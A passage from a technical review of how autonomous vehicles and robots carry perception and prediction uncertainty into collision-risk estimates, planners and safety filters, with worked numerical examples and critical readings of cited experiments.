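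A predictor that passes on only its most likely path can leave out even more. If a cyclist has a 60% chance of riding straight on and a 40% chance of turning across the robot's path, the planner gets no information about the turn. A wider margin around the straight path doesn't help, because the turn leads somewhere else. Averaging the two paths gives a route the cyclist will almost certainly not take.

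*Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation* (Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza, 2022) shows how much averaging proposed commands can hurt performance, using a simulated drone that flew through gates. The drone used one network to process the camera image and five to choose velocity commands. For each image, the software drew 32 samples of the perception network's output and fed each one to all five control networks, which gave 160 proposed commands. If half of these steer left and half right, their average steers straight ahead, possibly into an obstacle. With averaging, the drone passed 19.8 of 32 gates. It passed 28.9 when the software instead followed the control network whose commands varied least with the perception samples. This rule also chose the lowest of the proposed speeds, so slower flight may explain part of the gain. Still, adding the perception network's epistemic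 uncertainty helped much less when the software averaged the commands, raising the count only from 17.7 to 19.8.

### Forecasts from uncertain inputs

Predictors usually ignore upstream uncertainty, partly because of how researchers test them. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that standard benchmarks such as Argoverse isolate the predictor from all other modules. A model can therefore score well without handling a tracker's mistakes.

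The HAICU model of Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues predicts how road users will move when their class labels are uncertain. It extends an earlier predictor, Trajectron++, which has separate components for each class of road user and needs a single label to choose between them. HAICU uses the same components for every class and adds the full list of class probabilities to each road user's position, velocity and acceleration. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, summarize the history of these inputs and the influence of nearby road users. The model then outputs several possible futures, each with a probability and a spread.

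The Lyft dataset was unsuitable for testing this idea because it almost always gave one class nearly all the probability. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues therefore released PUP, a set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the unfiltered class probabilities from a working perception system. On PUP, Trajectron++'s forecasts of position three seconds ahead were off by 1.52 meters on average, compared with 1.35 meters for HAICU.

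However, a version of HAICU that received only the top class was off by 1.41 meters, so about two thirds of the improvement came from sharing components between classes. The probabilities accounted for the other 0.06 meters, which is barely larger than the statistical error. Their clearer benefit was that HAICU's forecasts gave the true path a significantly higher probability than the top-class version's did.

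Forecasts from uncertain labels are not necessarily better calibrated. When Shah and colleagues trained HAICU and Trajectron++ on PUP, HAICU had a slightly higher calibration error at three seconds (0.20 against 0.16), although it scored better in their closed-loop driving tests.

For uncertain positions and velocities, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues gave Trajectron++ the tracker's covariance as an extra input. They report that this alone doesn't change the spread of the forecasts, and they blame the training objective, which rewards the log-probability of the true position. For any single example, that reward is highest when the forecast is an infinitely narrow spike in the right place. They therefore subtract a penalty. Leaving out terms specific to the network's design, the model maximizes

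$$\log p(y\mid\hat x,\hat\Sigma)\;-\;D\bigl(p,\,\mathcal N(y,\hat\Sigma)\bigr),$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the tracker's estimates and covariances, $y$ is the true future position, and $\mathcal N(y,\hat\Sigma)$ is a normal distribution around it. $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In one dimension, a correctly centered forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, where the tracker's is 0.5, incurs a penalty of 0.48.

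With a real detector and tracker on the nuScenes driving dataset, this objective reduced the average error at three seconds from 3.66 to 3.09 meters. A region of two standard deviations should contain the true position 86% of the time, but it did so about 15% of the time for Trajectron++ and about 55% for the new model. If a planner used the new model's region as its margin, the road user would still be outside it almost half the time.

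The training objective is probably not the only cause of such overconfidence. Averaged over many similar cases, log-probability is highest when the forecast's spread matches the real one, but a model learns the right spread this way only if its training data contain the errors it will meet in use. Da Silva Martins and colleagues provide evidence for this. All the models in their main comparison accept a covariance, which the researchers compute roughly from the size of the detector's box, its confidence and the ambiguity between detections. One pedestrian predictor, trained on clean histories, had 95% regions that contained only 25.6% of outcomes when it ran on real tracker output. Adding slowly drifting errors to the training histories raised the share to 59.3%, and also training the predictor to match the forecasts of a second network that received clean histories raised it to 86.2%.

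These regions grew from 0.84 to 8.03 square meters, which leaves a planner less room. Another predictor improved from 83.3% to 97.5% while its regions shrank from 10.8 to 8.8 square meters. The benefit therefore varies a lot between models, and a covariance input is of little use to a model trained only on clean data.

A map that the vehicle builds from its own camera images is another uncertain input. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave predictors a margin of error for each point on the lane lines and road edges, and accuracy improved by up to 15%. In *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that these margins help mainly when a vehicle is about to change its motion, for example by starting a turn. In steady driving, which made up 52% of cases,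 they made forecasts worse by only about 2 millimeters.

### From position errors to a collision probability

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, by Xu, Park and colleagues at Cornell University, describes a complete pipeline for a robot that crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches. Each module passes its uncertainty to the next.

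The first module estimates the other vehicle's intent. It runs one filter for each maneuver (straight on, left or right). Each filter predicts the vehicle's next measured position, assuming the vehicle is making that maneuver. When a new measurement arrives, the module multiplies each maneuver's probability by the likelihood of the measurement under its filter, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if "left" and "straight on" each start at 0.5 and the measurement is four times as likely under "left", their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The module then merges the filters' estimates using the covariance formula above for uncertain detections, with the maneuver probabilities as weights.

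The forecasting module starts from the merged estimate. For each maneuver, it moves a small set of sample states forward through a model of a vehicle that steers to stay in its lane. The spread of the samples gives a covariance for each future step. Because the simulated vehicle corrects its course, this covariance doesn't grow without limit.

The robot's own position is also uncertain, so the collision module adds the covariance of that position to the forecast's. It then finds the step at which the outlines of the two vehicles come closest. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the combined error along the line between their centers. Let $d$ be the clearance, measured as the distance between the centers minus the radii of two circles that enclose the vehicles. The collision probability is

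$$P=1-\Phi(d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

Suppose the robot's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters and the other vehicle's forecast position has one of 0.4 meters. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 meters. A clearance of 1 meter is then two standard deviations, and the collision probability is 2.3%. The pipeline's limit is 1%, so the robot yields. If the localization module passes on only its best estimate, the combined standard deviation falls to 0.4 meters, the clearance becomes 2.5 standard deviations, and the probability drops to 0.6%. The robot then drives on in the same situation. Leaving out the 0.3-meter term changes the decision only for clearances between 0.93 and 1.16 meters.

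The result also depends on the errors being independent. If the robot measures the other vehicle's position relative to itself and then places both on a map, both map positions include the robot's localization error, which largely cancels out in the distance between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation in the example would be 0.36 meters and the collision probability 0.3%, so yielding would be unnecessary.

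The decision module uses only the most likely maneuver. If that maneuver's collision probability is at most 1%, the robot may use the whole lane. Otherwise, the module marks the area that the other vehicle would cover along its forecast path as unsafe. It then limits the robot to a rectangular section of the lane in front of that area, or lets it drive on if it has already reached the area. A model predictive controller plans a path to a goal inside the rectangle, and a safety filter adjusts the acceleration to keep the robot there.

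The covariances therefore affect only whether the probability exceeds 1%. The unsafe area follows the average forecast path and is no wider when the forecast is more uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* uses the same kind of information more fully. Its planner enlarges each obstacle according to the uncertainty in that obstacle's position, and handles uncertainty about the object's identity separately.

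The probability can also be inaccurate. The module computes it at the step with the smallest clearance, which may not be the riskiest, because forecasts become less certain further into the future. A clearance of 1 meter with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters gives a probability of 2.3%, but a clearance of 1.5 meters a second later, with a standard deviation of 1 meter, gives 6.7%. The module also compares the other vehicle's future positions with the robot's current position, even though the robot will have moved by then.

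### How well the pipeline worked

Xu and colleagues simulated 100 crossings of a four-way intersection in which the other vehicle chose its maneuver at random. They compared the pipeline with two other planners. The deterministic planner assumes the other vehicle keeps its current velocity. The chance-constrained planner uses the pipeline's own intent estimates and forecasts, but its optimization must satisfy the 1% limit at every step. They also ran the pipeline with one part altered at a time. The last column covers only successful crossings.

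| Version | Collisions | Crossings completed | Planning cycles without a solution | Time relative to an empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0 | 100 | 0% | 1.91 |
| Deterministic planner | 36 | 64 | 0% | 1.23 |
| Chance-constrained planner | 10 | 58 | 14.2% | 1.91 |
| Pipeline with random intent | 29 | 71 | 0% | 1.80 |
| Pipeline with constant-velocity forecast | 9 | 80 | 0% | 1.90 |
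| Pipeline with near-perfect localization | 5 | 95 | 0% | 1.87 |

Of the deterministic planner's 36 collisions, 35 happened when the other vehicle turned left, which a constant-velocity forecast cannot anticipate. Comparing this planner with the full pipeline therefore mostly shows the value of estimating intent. Comparing the chance-constrained planner with the full pipeline is a better test of how to use uncertainty, because both received the same forecasts. The clearance the chance-constrained planner required grew with the forecast uncertainty until it exceeded the width of the lane. The solver then had no solution, and the planner repeated its last workable command, which led to collisions. Braking instead might have prevented some of them.

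The results from the altered versions do not fully support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that intent, forecasting and localization covariances are each necessary. The random intent was wrong two thirds of the time, so its 29 collisions show the harm of false information rather than of missing probabilities. Similarly, the constant-velocity version replaces a good forecast with a poor one.

In the localization version, the researchers supplied near-perfect position measurements. If the measurements were that accurate, a small covariance was correct, yet the researchers attribute the five collisions to an underestimated covariance. The larger covariance in the full pipeline may instead have provided a margin for something else, such as braking distance. Chance could also explain the difference. If both versions had the same collision rate, all five collisions would occur in the altered one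 about 3% of the time.

Zero collisions in 100 trials is also consistent with a substantial risk. If the true collision rate were 3%, 100 trials would have no collisions about 5% of the time, and if it were 1%, this would happen 37% of the time. The pipeline also had no collisions in 100 trials at a three-way intersection and 100 with three other vehicles. Pooling all 300 trials lowers the upper limit on the collision rate to about 1%, but that limit applies only to the average across three different situations.

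Xu and colleagues also guarantee that the planner finds a solution, because the robot's rectangle always contains a straight path to the goal. This guarantee held in every altered version, including the one with 29 collisions, so it is not evidence of safety. A fast-moving robot may be unable to stop inside the rectangle.

Relying on the most likely maneuver is a more basic weakness. Suppose "straight on" has a probability of 0.55 and carries a 0.1% chance of collision, while "left" has a probability of 0.45 and carries a 50% chance. The pipeline compares only the 0.1% with its limit and lets the robot use the whole lane, although the total risk of collision is about 23%.

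Xu and colleagues reject a weighted average because it can understate the risk from an unlikely maneuver, but leaving that maneuver out understates the risk even more. They also argue that the merged covariance grows when the maneuvers are about equally likely, which makes the robot more cautious. But it grows only if the filters give different estimates of the vehicle's current state, and before a turn begins those estimates are nearly the same, even if the possible futures are very different.

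The researchers also ran the pipeline on small wheeled robots in a 3-by-3-meter test area. One robot crossed without a collision whether the other went straight, turned left or turned right, with smallest gaps of 9, 26 and 61 centimeters, respectively. In a fourth scenario, the other robot zigzagged, which matched none of these maneuvers. The intent probabilities fluctuated and the estimated risk stayed high, so the first robot held back until the other committed to a turn. It then crossed with a smallest gap of 26 centimeters.

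These runs show that the software is fast enough for a physical robot, but they don't test perception. A motion-capture system supplied both robots' positions 60 times a second, and the simulations added Gaussian noise, which suits the pipeline's Gaussian filters. Neither setup allowed the other vehicle to be missed or mistaken for something else. With onboard sensors, the covariance that reaches the planner may be much too small, as it was for the pedestrian predictor trained on clean histories. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 meters but the pipeline receives 0.25, a clearance of 1 meter counts as four standard deviations instead of two, and the computed collision probability is 0.003% instead of 2.3%.

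## Planning with uncertain predictions

Even with accurate covariances, the planner has to choose a path. Wide margins prevent collisions but leave less room to move, and a robot with no room left may stop in a dangerous place. Planners differ mainly in how they handle this trade-off.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, to a chosen value $\varepsilon$. For a clearance $d$ and a position error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the collision probability is $1-\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this to at most $\varepsilon$ and solving for $d$ gives

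$$d\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma .$$

The planner can then treat the forecast position as exact and keep this margin around it. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the multiplier $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so a standard deviation of 0.5 meters gives a margin of 1.2 meters, and one of 2 meters gives a margin of 4.7 meters, which is more than the width of a lane.

That limit covers a single moment, but a path with 20 time steps has 20 opportunities for a collision. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is no larger than the sum of the probabilities at each step:

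$$\Pr(\text{collision at any step})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t .$$

The planner can therefore divide a total risk of 1% among the 20 steps. Equal shares of 0.05% raise the multiplier to 3.29 and the two margins to 1.6 and 6.6 meters. Unequal shares can reduce the margin where space is tight. If 19 of the steps are in open space, the planner can give each of them 0.001% and leave 0.98% for the one step in a narrow gap. With the smaller standard deviation, the margin in the gap is then 1.2 meters again.

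Adding up the collision risks at each step overstates the total risk when forecast errors persist. If a forecast is off in the same direction at every step, the 20 possible collisions are nearly the same event, and the total risk is close to the largest risk at any single step.

Assuming a normal distribution can also make the margin too small. Suppose the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters for 95% of pedestrians and 2 meters for the 5% who change direction. The overall standard deviation is 0.66 meters, so a normal distribution gives a margin of 2.2 meters for a risk limit of 0.05%. The actual probability of exceeding that margin is about 0.7%, or 14 times the limit. Splitting the risk into small shares makes this worse, because small probabilities depend on the tails of the distribution, which engineers know least about.

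### The freezing robot problem

Forecasts become less certain further into the future, so the margins for later steps can fill all the free space. The optimization then has no solution, as sometimes happened with the chance-constrained planner that Xu and colleagues tested. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) call the resulting deadlock the robot freezing problem, citing Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on robots in dense crowds.

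One remedy is to plan a shorter time ahead and replan often, as model predictive control does. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. No plan for the whole 30-second run could satisfy the margins, so they used five-second plans and recomputed them twice a second. With a short horizon, however, the robot may drive into a position from which no safe plan exists. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) presents a planner that, if it finds a plan at the start, is guaranteed to find one at every later step.

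Another remedy is to model how people respond to the robot. A dense crowd may contain no gap wide enough for a robot, but people usually make room if the robot moves forward slowly. Forecasts that include this response leave more free space for the robot's path. Lindemann and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind give no quantifiable safety guarantee. If the model overestimates how readily people yield, the robot will move toward gaps that don't open.

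A planner can also heavily penalize violations of the margin rather than forbid them, which keeps the optimization solvable. Lindemann and colleagues did this at the intersection because their model of the car didn't match the simulator exactly. Because the planner can then violate the margin, the probability limit is no longer mathematically guaranteed.

### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits how often a plan may fail, but not how badly. Suppose a planner samples 100 possible futures. Plan A falls short of the required clearance by 0.1 meters in four of them, and plan B falls short by 2 meters in four. Both satisfy a chance constraint that allows a 5% probability of failure, although B is far more dangerous.

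Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. With $M$ samples, sorted so that $g_{(1)}$ is the largest shortfall,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{(i)},\qquad m=\lceil \beta M\rceil .$$

For $\beta$ = 5%, the planner averages the five worst futures. That gives 0.08 meters for plan A and 1.6 meters for plan B, so the planner chooses A.

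*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR in a driving planner. A diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, produces ten joint futures for the surrounding traffic. An optimizer then chooses the car's acceleration and steering, with a large penalty on the CVaR of the shortfall. In 100 closed-loop scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving, the car avoided collisions and stayed on its route in 96%, compared with 67% for an earlier planner that uses only the best forecast. In 100 scenarios from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the new planner succeeded in 92% and the earlier one in 93%.

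The Waymo result is weaker evidence for CVaR than it looks. When Meng and colleagues replaced the learned forecasts with a simple assumption of constant speed and turn rate, the success rate was still 91%. When they removed the network's initial guess for the car's own path, it fell to 66%. So most of the 29-point advantage probably comes from something other than the sampled futures. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and ten samples, the average also contains only the worst sample at each time step. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

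CVaR also depends on the samples. If a cyclist has a 2% chance of turning, ten samples from an accurate prediction will contain no turn 82% of the time. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) point out that a planner with the wrong distribution can make dangerous decisions even if it is highly risk-averse. Without assuming a distribution, they use conformal methods to limit a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. In simulated obstacle avoidance, their method was safer than a standard risk-aware planner and took less time to compute.

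### Contingency plans

All these methods choose one path that has to work for every future the planner considers. A contingency plan has several branches that share their first part. If scenario $k$ has probability $p_k$ and $J_k(u^k)$ is the cost of the actions $u^k$ in that scenario, the planner solves

$$\min_{u^1,\dots,u^K}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,J_k(u^k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u^1_t=\dots=u^K_t\;\text{ for } t\le t_b ,$$

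where each branch must also be safe in its own scenario. The actions are the same up to the branching time $t_b$ because the robot doesn't yet know which scenario is real.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second, 25 meters from a point where a cyclist may turn across its path. A single path that is safe whether or not the cyclist turns has to stop before that point, and the smoothest way to do so is to start braking at once. If the cyclist's intention will be clear within a second, the car can keep its speed for that second. It then has 15 meters left and can stop in 10 by braking firmly, at 5 meters per second squared. If the intention takes two seconds to become clear, keeping the same speed would leave only 5 meters, so the part of the plan shared by both cases has to be slower, at no more than about 8.7 meters per second.

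The safety of each branch doesn't depend on the probabilities. If the predictor gives the turn a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.4, the plan may be uncomfortable, but the robot can still stop for the cyclist. This is an advantage over Xu and colleagues' pipeline, which checks only the most likely maneuver.

A branching plan fails if the uncertainty lasts longer than the planner assumed, or if a road user does something that none of the branches covers. The number of branches also grows quickly. Four road users with three possible maneuvers each give 81 combinations, and letting each of them choose again at a second branching time raises that to 6,561. Planners therefore have to leave out most combinations, possibly including a dangerous one.

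### Belief-space planning

A contingency plan waits for information that will arrive anyway. Belief-space planning also considers actions that would produce information, such as moving sideways to see past a parked van. The planner works with a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state of the world, and predicts how each observation $o$ would change it. The lowest expected cost from a belief is

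$$V(b)=\min_a\Bigl[c(b,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Bigr],$$

where $c(b,a)$ is the expected immediate cost of action $a$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking that action and observing $o$. An action can therefore be worthwhile only because it leads to a better-informed decision.

The value of information depends strongly on its accuracy. In the earlier example of a drone and a possible wire, a collision has a loss of 100, a detour has a loss of 5, and the probability of a wire is 0.3. A second look that is always right is worth up to 3.5. If the look is right only 90% of the time, a result of "no wire" still leaves a 4.5% chance of one, so flying straight on has an expected loss of 4.5, almost as much as the detour. The look is then worth only 0.3, so it isn't worthwhile if the delay adds a loss greater than that. At 99% accuracy, the look is worth about 3.2.

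The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With five possible actions and four possible observations, each step multiplies the number of cases by 20, giving 3.2 million after five steps and about 10 trillion after ten. Practical planners therefore examine only a small sample of the cases. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds a "shield" to such a planner to keep its actions safe. The shield is built from conformal regions around the predicted positions of other agents.

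Some planners account for future uncertainty but don't act to gain information. For one such planner, described in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how uncertainty about a vehicle's motion grows along a planned path. The planner adjusted the speed of a full-size off-road vehicle to the terrain over miles of driving.

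Disagreement within an ensemble takes much less computation than a full belief, but *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that using it as a substitute may miss uncertainty about things the robot cannot observe, such as vehicles hidden from view. If all the networks predict that the visible road will stay empty, they agree even when a car is waiting behind a van.

### Conformal margins around predicted paths

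Conformal prediction can replace the Gaussian margin with one computed from recorded prediction errors. Lindemann and colleagues forecast pedestrians' paths with a recurrent network and use split conformal prediction to choose a radius $C$ for each number of steps ahead. They again use Boole's inequality, giving each step an error rate of $\delta/T$ to limit the probability of failure to $\delta$ over a run of $T$ steps. The planner keeps its usual safety distance plus $C$ from each forecast position.

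The intersection experiment used 1,500 calibration recordings, with $\delta$ = 5% and $T$ = 30. Each step has an error rate of 0.17%, which makes $C$ the second-largest of the 1,500 errors. Because the margin depends on so few extreme cases, it could change considerably with a new set of recordings.

The car violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, which nearly rules out a true rate above 5%. In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, the researchers checked all 20 steps of each forecast at once. The regions contained the whole path in 498 of 500 cases (99.6%), more than the guaranteed 95%. Part of this excess probably comes from Boole's inequality, and it leaves the robot less room to move. Replanning recovered some of that room, lowering the average cost of the robot's movements from 414 to 367.

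The guarantee requires a solution at every step and pedestrians who don't react to the car. The simulated pedestrians met the second condition because they followed prerecorded paths. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the researchers chose $T$ = 30, so the theorem guarantees the 5% limit for only half of each run. The same calculation gives a 10% limit for a whole run, even ignoring the violations that the planner penalized but allowed. The good result is evidence that the margins worked in this simulation, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it.

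In later work, Dixit and colleagues adjust the regions during operation with the update rule of Gibbs and Candès. The guarantee then holds for the long-run average instead of for each run. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller to a planner for unfamiliar situations.

### Conformal decision theory

Regions that cover every pedestrian also respond to errors that don't matter. If a forecast is wrong about someone on the far side of a square, the regions around everyone may grow and block the robot's path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the decision itself. A single number $\lambda_t$ sets how aggressive the robot is, and after each step the software updates it by

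$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-\ell_t),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss that the robot actually incurred, $\varepsilon$ is the target, and $\eta$ is the step size. In one simulated example, $\lambda_t$ is the speed of a conveyor belt and $\ell_t$ is the share of items that a robot arm fails to grasp. If more than 5% of grasps fail, the belt slows down, and otherwise it speeds up. Over 1,000 simulations, the average failure rate stayed within the 5% target.

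The guarantee needs no assumption about the forecasts. It requires only that some setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ exists such that, after at most $K$ steps at or below it, the average loss is within the target. This stops $\lambda_t$ from falling without limit, and the average loss after $t$ steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}}}{\eta}+K\right).$$

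Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on one recorded scene of pedestrians, which a simulated robot had to cross. The planner balances getting close to its goal against keeping away from the nearest person. The update rule makes the planner more cautious whenever someone is within two meters and less cautious otherwise. The researchers compared the method with Dixit and colleagues' adaptive regions and with two planners that had fixed levels of caution.

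| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance to nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Adaptive regions, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes, in all three |
| Adjusts decisions, $\eta$ = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Adjusts decisions, $\eta$ = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |
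| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

The robot moved faster when its decisions were adjusted directly than when it used the adaptive regions, and it avoided collisions if the step size was large enough. With the very cautious planner, the robot kept away from the crowd and never reached its goal. With the adaptive regions, the robot sometimes had no path left and stopped, and pedestrians then walked into it. These collisions are partly an artifact of the test, because recorded pedestrians cannot step around a stationary robot as real ones would.

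Like Gibbs and Candès' guarantee, this one limits only an average, in this case an average distance of at least two meters. The planner that ignores people averaged 4.1 meters and still hit someone. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the lack of collisions at large step sizes, which comes from the planner's quick reaction to nearby people. If the loss counted collisions instead, the guarantee would apply to them directly, but the robot would become more cautious only after hitting someone.

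### Planning against disagreement among models

The methods so far mostly deal with uncertainty about other road users. A learned planner may also be wrong about what good driving looks like on an unfamiliar road. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network $k$ gives a candidate path $y$ in scene $x$ a likelihood $q_k(y\mid x)$ of coming from the expert. Leaving out the term for reaching the destination, their planner chooses

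$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x),$$

which is the path with the best score from its harshest critic. A second version averages the scores. If three networks score a path at −1, −1 and −8, its average is −3.3, which beats a path that all three score at −4. The worst-case version prefers the second path.

The researchers trained the networks on one simulated town and tested them on types of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of successful trips.

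| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best-case score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst-case score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The best-case version serves as a control. It uses the same kind of ensemble but relies on whichever network gives the highest score, and it did worse than a single network on two of the three road types, so the benefit comes from how the planner uses the networks' disagreement. The car still failed on most roundabouts, probably because planning for the worst case cannot help if none of the networks gives a high score to a workable path. The tests also assumed perfect knowledge of the car's position. *Mimir* (2025) objects that training several models for ensemble-based planning greatly increases the resources needed for deployment.

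The benefit was smaller for a later planner that samples many paths from a diffusion model. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a simple rule based on the uncertainty of the samples raised the planner's closed-loop driving score by 1.7%.

### Planners that penalize learned risk

As of 2026, many planners use a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from each candidate action. If a planner chooses the candidate with the highest predicted score, that score will tend to be too high, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will be about 1.5 too high on average, or about 2.5 with 100 candidates. Searching more candidates therefore turns up more of the model's mistakes, which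 are most common for maneuvers that are rare in the training data.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, address this by training on staged failures. They let poorly trained drivers crash in simulation, and recorded about 30,000 collisions. From these, part of the network learned to predict the probability of a collision for each candidate action sequence. Every tenth of a second, the planner scores 135 candidates in each of two rounds by

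$$J(a)=\hat R(a)-50\,\bar\rho(a),$$

where $\hat R(a)$ is the predicted reward and $\bar\rho(a)$ is the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the next 1.6 seconds.

Each addition was tested in closed loop on 76 simulated routes, with three runs per route. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

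| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Runs that ended blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no planning | 0.647 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 14.9% |
| Planning without the risk penalty | 0.620 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 7.0% |
| With the risk penalty | 0.702 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.8% |
| With further training on its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 6.6% |
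| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 0.801 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 11.0% |

The comparison between the second and third versions is better evidence than most, because they share the same network and differ only in the penalty. The penalty raised the driving score by 0.082, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.131. The share of blocked runs didn't rise, so the penalty didn't make the car freeze. The retrained version had fewer collisions but was blocked more often, and its gain in driving score was not statistically significant.

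The penalty accounts for the danger the network predicts, but not for gaps in what the network has learned. The network may predict a low probability of collision even in a situation unlike any it was trained on. Further training on the planner's own driving brought no improvement in the two towns that supplied no training data.

Other planners published in 2026 also score candidate actions by learned risk. *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2026) reports better results than earlier methods in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *CorrRisk-WM* (Guo and Langari, 2026) predicts risk separately for each candidate path, since the same cyclist may threaten one path and not another. Its planned paths collided with recorded traffic in 4.88% of cases, the lowest rate among the methods it compared. *RiskWorld* (2026) changes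 the planned path only when the predicted future risk justifies it, and reports the lowest collision rate at three seconds among the methods it compared. Both collision rates come from checking planned paths against recordings, so they don't measure what happens when other drivers respond to the car.

The best version of Qu and colleagues' planner still hit another vehicle about every 6 kilometers in dense simulated traffic. The simulator gave it an exact map of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and a real car doesn't have such a map.

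## Controllers and safety filters that allow for estimation error

A planner can spend a tenth of a second or more comparing possible futures. The controller below it usually has less time, so engineers often describe uncertainty to it more simply, with an error bound such as "the true distance is within 5 meters of the measured one". The controller then allows only commands that are safe for every distance within the bound. This works if the bound is correct, which is hard to ensure when a neural network supplies the measurement.

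### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. For a car approaching a parked truck, $h$ can be the remaining distance. A safety filter keeps $h$ from becoming negative by limiting how fast it falls:

$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u$ is the command, $\dot h$ is the resulting rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the planner's command meets this condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does.

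Suppose the car can set its speed $v$ directly. Then $\dot h=-v$, and the condition becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the car may drive at up to 10 meters per second when it is 20 meters from the truck, and up to 1 meter per second when it is 2 meters away.

The condition uses the true state, but the robot has only an estimate $\hat x$. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten it by an amount proportional to the error bound $\varepsilon$:

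$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\varepsilon\,(L_1+L_2\lVert u\rVert)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(\hat x).$$

The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ bound how much an error in the state can change the other terms. For the car, $L_1=\alpha$ and $L_2=0$, so the condition is $v\le\alpha(\hat d-\varepsilon)$, where $\hat d$ is the measured distance. An error bound of 4 meters lowers the permitted speed at a measured distance of 20 meters from 10 to 8 meters per second. The $L_2$ term matters for robots whose response to a command depends on their state, because a strong command is then riskier when the state is uncertain.

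A real car cannot change its speed instantly. It needs room for the distance it covers before the brakes act and for the braking itself:

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}\;\le\;\hat d-\varepsilon .$$

With a reaction time $t_r$ of 1 second and braking $b$ of 5 meters per second squared, the permitted speeds are:

| Error bound | Truck measured at 40 m | Truck measured at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 15.6 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
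| 2 m | 15.1 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| 5 m | 14.4 m/s | 3.7 m/s |
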